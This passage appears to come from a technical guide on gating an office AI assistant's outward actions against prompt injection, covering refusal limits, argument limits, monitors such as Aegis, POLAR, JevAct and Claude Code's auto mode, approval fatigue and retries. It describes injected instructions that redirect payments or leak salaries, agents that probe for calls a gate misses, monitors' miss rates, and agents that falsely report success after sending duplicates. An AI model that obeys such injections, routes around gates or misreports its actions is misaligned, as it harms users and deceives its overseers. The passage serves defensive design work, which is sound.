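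U = (1 − f) × U₀ + f × U₁

If a removal were as damaging as Tool Filter is on DTap, the success rate would be 80.7% without a removal (U₀) and 29.0% after one (U₁). Average success would then be 78.1% if 5% of legitimate sessions crossed the threshold, and 65.2% if 30% did. The real loss should be smaller, because a removal that leaves the reading and drafting tools in place is less damaging than a filter that may withhold almost any tool.

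How much benign utility an agent loses under Tool Filter also depends heavily on the model that picks the tools. On AgentDojo, benign utility was 34.5% with GPT-4.1, but 62.8% with GPT-4o in the AgenTRIM experiments.

Benchmarks can overstate how much over-removal harms office work. A fixed check for a sent email will score a finished draft as a failure, even though an employee could send it in a moment.

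### Fallbacks for the office assistant

The developer should choose the fallbacks before deployment, because an assistant that has just read a hidden instruction is poorly placed to invent one.

| What has happened | Fallback | What the employee gets |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has lost its outward tools but can still draft | A draft in place of a sent message | The complete reply, marked as unsent |
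| The score has reached 0.9 and drafting is gone too | A partial result | The delivery date and the name of the file it came from |
| The task needs a decision the assistant may not make | A handover to a person | The request, the proposed message and the reason for the restriction |
| The assistant keeps running into refusals | An orderly stop | A list of what it finished and what it did not |

A draft is the best of these options for the supplier task because it preserves nearly all the work. It can still be unsafe, since the hidden instruction may have changed the address or added the salaries below the signature. The application should therefore display the recipient and any attachments prominently, and mention that the assistant has read a salary file so the employee knows to check for salary data.

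When the assistant can complete only part of a task, it should distinguish what it found from what it could not do. For example, it could write, "The plan gives 14 May as the delivery date, and I have not contacted the supplier." If it only apologized vaguely, the employee would have to repeat the search.

A handover works only if somebody is available to take it. If the person who has to approve a message is away, the software should keep the request pending and let the agent finish the parts of the task that don't depend on the approval.

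An orderly stop includes cleaning up unfinished work. Suppose the assistant also had a tool for editing documents and had written "supplier informed" in the project plan, but had not yet informed the supplier. Stopping at that point would leave a false record. The software should restore the earlier version of the plan, because the assistant may no longer have the editing tool.

### How many refusals should end the session

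For the office assistant, a sensible limit is to end the session after three refusals in a row. Ending it after the first would be too strict because some refusals are mistakes, as with the baggage check. *LEANGUARD* also found that agents given feedback later completed about one in eleven refused actions properly.

Allowing many more than three consecutive rejections gains almost nothing. Sah and colleagues recorded 2,414 streaks of rejections, and over 95% of them ended after one. Only 28 reached three. In those cases the verifier rejected the proposals for the same reason every time, which suggests that the agent was stuck. The test software then let the third proposal through so that the run could continue, but only one of the 28 tasks succeeded. A real gate should block the third proposal and stop the run.

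Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar limit in its auto mode, which Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates to 24 March 2026. A classifier reviews each call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a block redirects the agent to a different approach, and if blocks continue, the agent eventually asks the user for permission. Two unofficial guides, *Claude Code Auto Mode* and Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, give the limit as three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Reaching the limit pauses auto mode and leaves the session open.

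The second limit, on total refusals, is necessary because an agent can alternate between refused and permitted calls. If the assistant searches the mailbox between attempts to send, it never reaches three refusals in a row. A limit of twenty is reasonable for a coding session with hundreds of calls, but the supplier task needs only about five calls, so a limit of five refusals would suit it better. That number is a judgment, and a developer should adjust it after looking at real sessions.

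The software should count refusals by effect, so a blocked `send_email` followed by a blocked `share_file` to the same person counts as two attempts at the same thing. Stopping the assistant immediately is justified if it tries to upload the budget sheet with `run_command` after receiving a clear notice that sending is off, because it is then unlikely to be just continuing an earlier plan.

A low limit on refusals lets attackers interrupt work easily, since a hidden instruction that provokes three refusals will end the session. If the agent stops in an orderly way, the employee loses some time but keeps the draft. Without a limit, the same instruction could make the agent keep trying different tools and arguments until it found a call the gate didn't cover.

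## Gating messages and other actions that cannot be undone

A limit on refusals stops an agent that keeps trying, but a harmful email has to get past the gate only once. If the agent emails a supplier a budget sheet that includes salaries, nobody can reverse the disclosure once the supplier has read it. The email may also harm people outside the conversation, such as the colleagues whose pay is in the sheet.

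Whether an external action is harmful often depends on the recipient, attachment or amount rather than the tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's simulated bank. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, so the correct call changes scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name must allow both or block both.

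### Limiting the arguments

An argument limit leaves the tool available but restricts the values the agent can pass to it. If `send_email` accepts only addresses already in the thread, the assistant can answer the supplier but can't send the budget sheet to the outside address in the hidden instruction. Removing `send_email` would block both the budget sheet and the reply to the supplier.

| Argument | Possible limit | What it stops |
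|---|---|---|
| Recipient | People in the thread to whom the employee has written before | Mail to an attacker's address |
| Attachment | Files that the employee named in her request | Sending the budget sheet |
| Number of messages | One per request | A flood of mail to her contacts |
| Text | A fixed sentence with a space for a date | Salaries pasted into the reply |

If the recipient limit allows replies to anyone in the thread, an attacker can get around it by copying an accomplice into the original message or by setting a separate reply-to address. Allowing only people the employee has written to before prevents both, but it also blocks her first reply to a new supplier.

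Limiting a tool's arguments is better than removing the tool when the task needs it and code can tell a harmful call from a harmless one. The thread rule works well at a score of 0.3, when the assistant has read only the supplier's message. It is not enough at 0.7, because the assistant could put the salaries in the text of a permitted reply. The developer could then remove `send_email` and offer a narrower tool that accepts only a thread and a date. The assistant could still finish the supplier task, and the worst it could send would be a wrong date.

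Because a well-chosen limit rarely stops legitimate work, it has a small *L* in the cost formula and can apply from the first step.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much unnecessary access different defences leave open. Their test, Ajar, presents each defence with tool calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones it would allow, even if no agent ever proposed them. An unnecessary read or draft counts as 1, and an irreversible action that affects a third party or moves money counts as 27. The weights are a judgment, but they prevent a defence from scoring well just by blocking harmless reads. Two of the five defences left almost the same weighted share of unnecessary access open (a difference of less than 0.009), but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks under the slightly stricter one. Strict limits therefore don't have to make an agent less useful.

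### Four designs for the gate

After choosing the limits, the developer has to decide when a permitted message actually leaves.

| Design | Delay | Failure it prevents | Failure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate check | Milliseconds for rules, seconds for a model | A call that breaks a known rule | False blocks |
| Draft needing approval | Until the employee looks at it | Errors that she notices | Replies that wait overnight, and approval without reading |
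| Outbox with a delay | A fixed time, such as two minutes | Problems that come to light during the delay | Messages that are out of date when they leave |
| Prepare, then commit | One extra step, plus any checks | Changes after the check, and half-finished combinations | Prepared actions that nobody completes |

A developer can combine these. For example, a message could pass an immediate check and then wait in an outbox.

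### An immediate check: Aegis

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a program that checks each call before it runs:

1. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, up to 32 levels deep in nested data.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as commands smuggled into a database query and attempts to read password files.
3. It applies the developer's own policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

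While a call is on hold, the agent can't run any tool or continue reasoning. Aegis checks for the reviewer's decision every two seconds for up to five minutes.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, along with 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. An agent's model usually takes at least a second to respond, so the user would not notice the delay.

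This is a very small test. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, a system that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. The sample was not random, because Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks from documented techniques, and the patterns cover six of the suite's seven categories. Only two attacks tried to send data out, which is the main danger for the office assistant. Patterns like these would probably miss a polite email that mentions a colleague's salary, because it contains no database command or password file. The false-block rate is also uncertain, since six in 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

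### How false blocks add up

A rate of 1.2% sounds low, but an agent may make many calls in one task. If the errors are independent and each harmless call has a chance *q* of a false block, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At 1.2% per call, this gives 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%, for a 50-call task and about 6% for the five calls in the supplier task.

However, errors are rarely independent. All six of Aegis's false blocks came from database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, and such queries resemble a common attack. Suppose that one task in ten uses these queries and that Aegis wrongly blocks 12% of the calls in those tasks and none elsewhere. The overall rate is still 1.2%, but only about 10% of 50-call tasks have a false block. Those tasks average six each, which would make the agent nearly useless for them. Fixing how Aegis handles these queries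 would help far more than adjusting a general threshold.

A false removal does much more harm than a false refusal because it also blocks later messages. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send 50 routine delivery notices, and the check wrongly flags 1.2% of them. If each flag blocks only that notice, the assistant fails to send 50 × 0.012 = 0.6 notices on average. If the first flag removes `send_email` for the rest of the session, notice *k* goes out only if the check has flagged none of the first *k*. The expected number of unsent notices is then the sum of 1 − 0.988ᵏ for *k* from 1 to 50, which is about 12.7, or about 21 times as many.

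This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for removing a tool than for refusing a call. The software could refuse the first suspicious message and remove `send_email` only after a second warning of a different kind.

### Scoring reversibility: POLAR

Another way to decide which calls to block is to check whether they can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility using a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact reversal scores up to 1. A partial remedy, such as a cancellation with a fee, scores less. An action that uses something up or has an external side effect scores 0.

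Before a call runs, POLAR works backwards to find a sequence of steps that would undo it. The score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

If one step scores 1 and another 0.6, the sequence scores 0.6. POLAR blocks a call when it finds no complete sequence or when the score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two did worse. In retail, five of the six did worse, by up to 0.24. There, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

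Even the airline gains may not come from the reversibility score. The airline list contains no exact reversals, so a version of POLAR that recognised only exact reversals blocked nearly every change. That version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Kang and colleagues accept that they have not shown that POLAR does better than refusing nearly every change. They also point out that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

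For the office assistant, `send_email` would always score 0, so POLAR would block every reply to the supplier. A reversibility score is better used to choose which calls need approval or a delay. POLAR has a mode that asks the user to confirm, but Kang and colleagues withheld that mode's comparative results because the surviving records conflict.

### Decision Gate: code checks and a model judge

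*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a "decision gate" that combines rules with a model. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into ordinary code and a set of yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks facts in the records, such as how long ago the customer booked. A separate model, Kev, answers the questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. Kev produces a probability for each answer instead of text, and JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If the proposed change fails these checks, the agent receives the reason and can revise it.

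These are the success rates on 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without any check | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

The code accounts for most of the gain. Adding Kev's questions raised the rate by only four points, or two tasks in a single run. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, sending calls back at random helped as much as the full gate, so that model's gain may have come just from getting a second attempt.

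In the main airline tests, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for the other two. All eight models improved on telecom tasks, but the usual failure there was giving up too early, so the gain is weak evidence about stopping harmful actions. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

In a separate test on 260 changes, Kev's questions flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect changes and 2 of the 159 correct ones. Forty-two of the incorrect changes violated nothing the questions covered, because the questions came from the company's policy and not from the user's request. An email to the wrong supplier could pass in the same way if company policy allows mail to suppliers.

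Once the agent has used its two revisions, JevAct lets the next proposal through unchecked, much like the test software in *The Verifier Tax*. JevAct would therefore need a stricter limit for email.

### Rules compared with model judges

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a widely used model judge. A fast first stage is tuned to block too much, and a second stage reasons about the calls the first one flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous calls missed from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions.

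| Check | Time per check | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis's patterns | 8.3 milliseconds | 1.2% of 500 | 0 of 48 |
| Kev's questions in JevAct | About 2.7 seconds | 1.3% of 159 | 68% of 101 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Not published | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 real cases, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |

The systems can't be ranked from these rows, because each test used different calls. The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

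Rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what somebody has written down. A judge can handle unfamiliar wording and context, but its mistakes are harder to predict. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history. Similarly, a judge might treat "reply to the supplier" as permission to attach the project plan.

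besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of an outside stress test with a less favourable result. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The test deliberately varied how risky and far-reaching the requested changes were, so it is not an estimate of ordinary performance, but it suggests that the 17% may not hold for harder requests.

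Some effects don't appear in the tool call. In two cases from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed a user-requested command that had a hidden effect. One command overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. The paper's system first runs the command in an isolated copy and shows a reviewing model what changed, which was enough to block both. The median approval took 3.2 seconds. Software can't test in advance how a supplier will react to an email, but it can expand a mailing list to show everyone who would receive the message.

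For the office assistant, rules should check addresses, attachments and amounts, since code can read these facts. A judge can then look for salary information in the text. Either check should be able to hold the message, and the judge should not be able to overrule a failed rule.

### Drafts and approval fatigue

When a message needs approval, the assistant drafts it, the employee reads it with the recipients and attachments in view, and the executor sends exactly the version she approved. She can catch mistakes that no rule describes, such as a date from an old plan. But the message waits until she is available, and she may approve it without reading it.

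People approve almost everything when software asks them often. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

A controlled study in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

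Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had little to lose in a practice environment. An employee about to send a message under her own name may well read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made the test easier for a judge whose main weakness is deciding what the user has consented to. Still, the drop after 50 prompts is a strong argument against asking for approval at every step.

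The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of these rejections are surely about taste and not safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention when asked about something substantive. The employee should therefore see the finished message and not a prompt such as "Allow `send_email`?". The assistant can ask for approval once per outside message and never for searches or drafts.

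Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. In an office, the equivalent would be a large payment or a message containing confidential data.

### An outbox that delays sending

With an outbox, the executor accepts the message but holds it for a fixed time, such as two minutes. The employee can cancel it during that time, and so can the software if the risk score rises. The executor checks the permitted set again before sending the message.

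Delaying a message in an outbox helps only if a monitor or a person can catch a mistake before the message is sent. Two minutes is plenty for a monitor that lags by two seconds, and it gives an employee watching the screen time to notice a wrong name. The delay doesn't help if she is in a meeting and the monitor misses the mistake. An outbox therefore suits routine messages, where waiting for approval would do more harm than the occasional mistake.

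A message can also become wrong while it waits. If the supplier writes again after one minute to cancel the order, the held reply no longer makes sense, so the software should stop it when a new message arrives in the thread. The assistant must describe the message as "scheduled" until it is sent, or the employee may not realise that she can still cancel it.

### Preparing, then committing

Some tasks work only if several actions all succeed. Suppose the employee wants the assistant to share the project plan with the supplier and email them the link. If the assistant sends the email first and the sharing then fails, the supplier receives a broken link.

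A two-step design separates the work from its effects:

1. The assistant prepares both actions, and the software saves a fixed copy of the email and the exact sharing settings.
2. The software checks both, including whether the supplier's address is valid and whether the assistant may share the file.
3. If both pass, the executor commits them, starting with the one that is easier to reverse.
4. If the sharing fails, the executor discards the email.

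Databases can often guarantee that either all the changes happen or none do, but a mail server can't, so the best the developer can do is send the email last. The design also leaves prepared actions behind if the program crashes between the steps. These need an expiry time, especially if preparing one reserves something, such as money for a payment.

### When a retry sends the message twice

Any design that eventually sends a message can send it twice. If the executor passes an email to the mail service and gets no response, the service may have sent the email, failed to send it, or still be processing it. The executor can't distinguish these cases, so retrying may send a duplicate.

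In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services, including a mail service, and deliberately introduced faults of this kind. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate after each fault.

| What happened to the first request | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the answer was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
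| It was still on its way | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | A success message | 74% |

The strongest models handle the first fault well because they check whether the action happened before trying again. That check fails when the request is still on its way. Suppose the assistant sends an email at 10:00:00, finds the Sent folder empty at 10:00:30 and sends it again. If the first email leaves at 10:01:30, the supplier gets both emails.

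Waiting longer helps only if the maximum delay is short and known. When the delay was always 90 seconds and the agent waited two minutes before checking, the action happened exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours and the agent waited up to an hour, the figure was only 84%.

An idempotency key works better. The executor attaches this label to a request so that the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. Across the faults Li tested, offering keys for every action that changes something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. When agents reused the original key after a late request, no retry produced a duplicate.

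*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. This could fail for email, because the key would change if the model reworded the message before retrying or if the retry fell in the next time period. It is safer for the executor to create the key when it prepares the message and to keep the two together.

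Li's mail service accepts no keys, so the developer should turn off automatic retries for `send_email` and have the executor ask the employee when it is unclear whether an email was sent. The agent's report is unreliable here, since agents claimed success in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate.

### When the risk service is down

The software that scores risk can crash or lose its connection. When that happens, a gate that fails open lets calls run without a score, while one that fails closed blocks them. A single setting for the whole agent would be a mistake, because an error does much more harm with some types of action than with others.

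| Action class | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and reading ordinary mail | Fail open | Nothing leaves, and the software can add the risk to the score later |
| Opening confidential files | Fail closed | Secrets would enter the conversation without raising the score |
| Saving drafts | Fail open | The employee can delete them |
| Sending, sharing and paying | Fail closed, with the action on hold | Nobody can reverse a mistake |

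The system should probably hold messages during a scoring outage, even though the overall share of sessions that go wrong may be far below the threshold. Without a score, that share is the best estimate of *p* in the cost formula, but it is a poor guide because an attacker who can cause the outage also chooses when it happens. Holding messages also causes fairly little disruption if the employee can send the drafts herself.

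Failing closed can do harm when a message is urgent, such as a warning to customers about a dangerous product. The developer can prepare by approving the exact text and recipient list in advance and letting only that message through during an outage.

A gate can also fail open in less obvious ways, as in JevAct, where an error in the policy code counts as finding no violation. Aegis takes the safer approach of treating a call as suspicious when its arguments are too deeply nested to read completely.

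### Removals that somebody triggers on purpose

Automatic removal gives outsiders a way to stop the agent from working. In the office example, anyone who gets the assistant to read two outside emails can remove its access to `send_email` and `share_file`. A single email with a well-known injection phrase might be enough if the detector gives it a high score, even if the model doesn't obey the phrase.

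Faults can have the same effect. If an update makes the detector flag the company's standard email footer, every assistant there could lose its outward tools in one morning.

Raising the threshold would reduce these interruptions but let more real attacks through, so it is better to limit what each removal affects. The software can quarantine the suspicious message and restart the task from a point saved before the assistant read it. It can also use a separate session for each thread, so that one sender can't affect replies to everybody else. An alert when removals suddenly increase would help staff find a faulty detector quickly, and they should be able to switch back to the detector's previous version without turning off the gate.

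An attacker might also trigger removals to tire the employee out. If the assistant asks her to approve every message, she may be reading much less carefully by the fiftieth, and the attacker can time the harmful request to arrive then. The application should therefore limit how many approvals it requests each day and leave the remaining messages as drafts.
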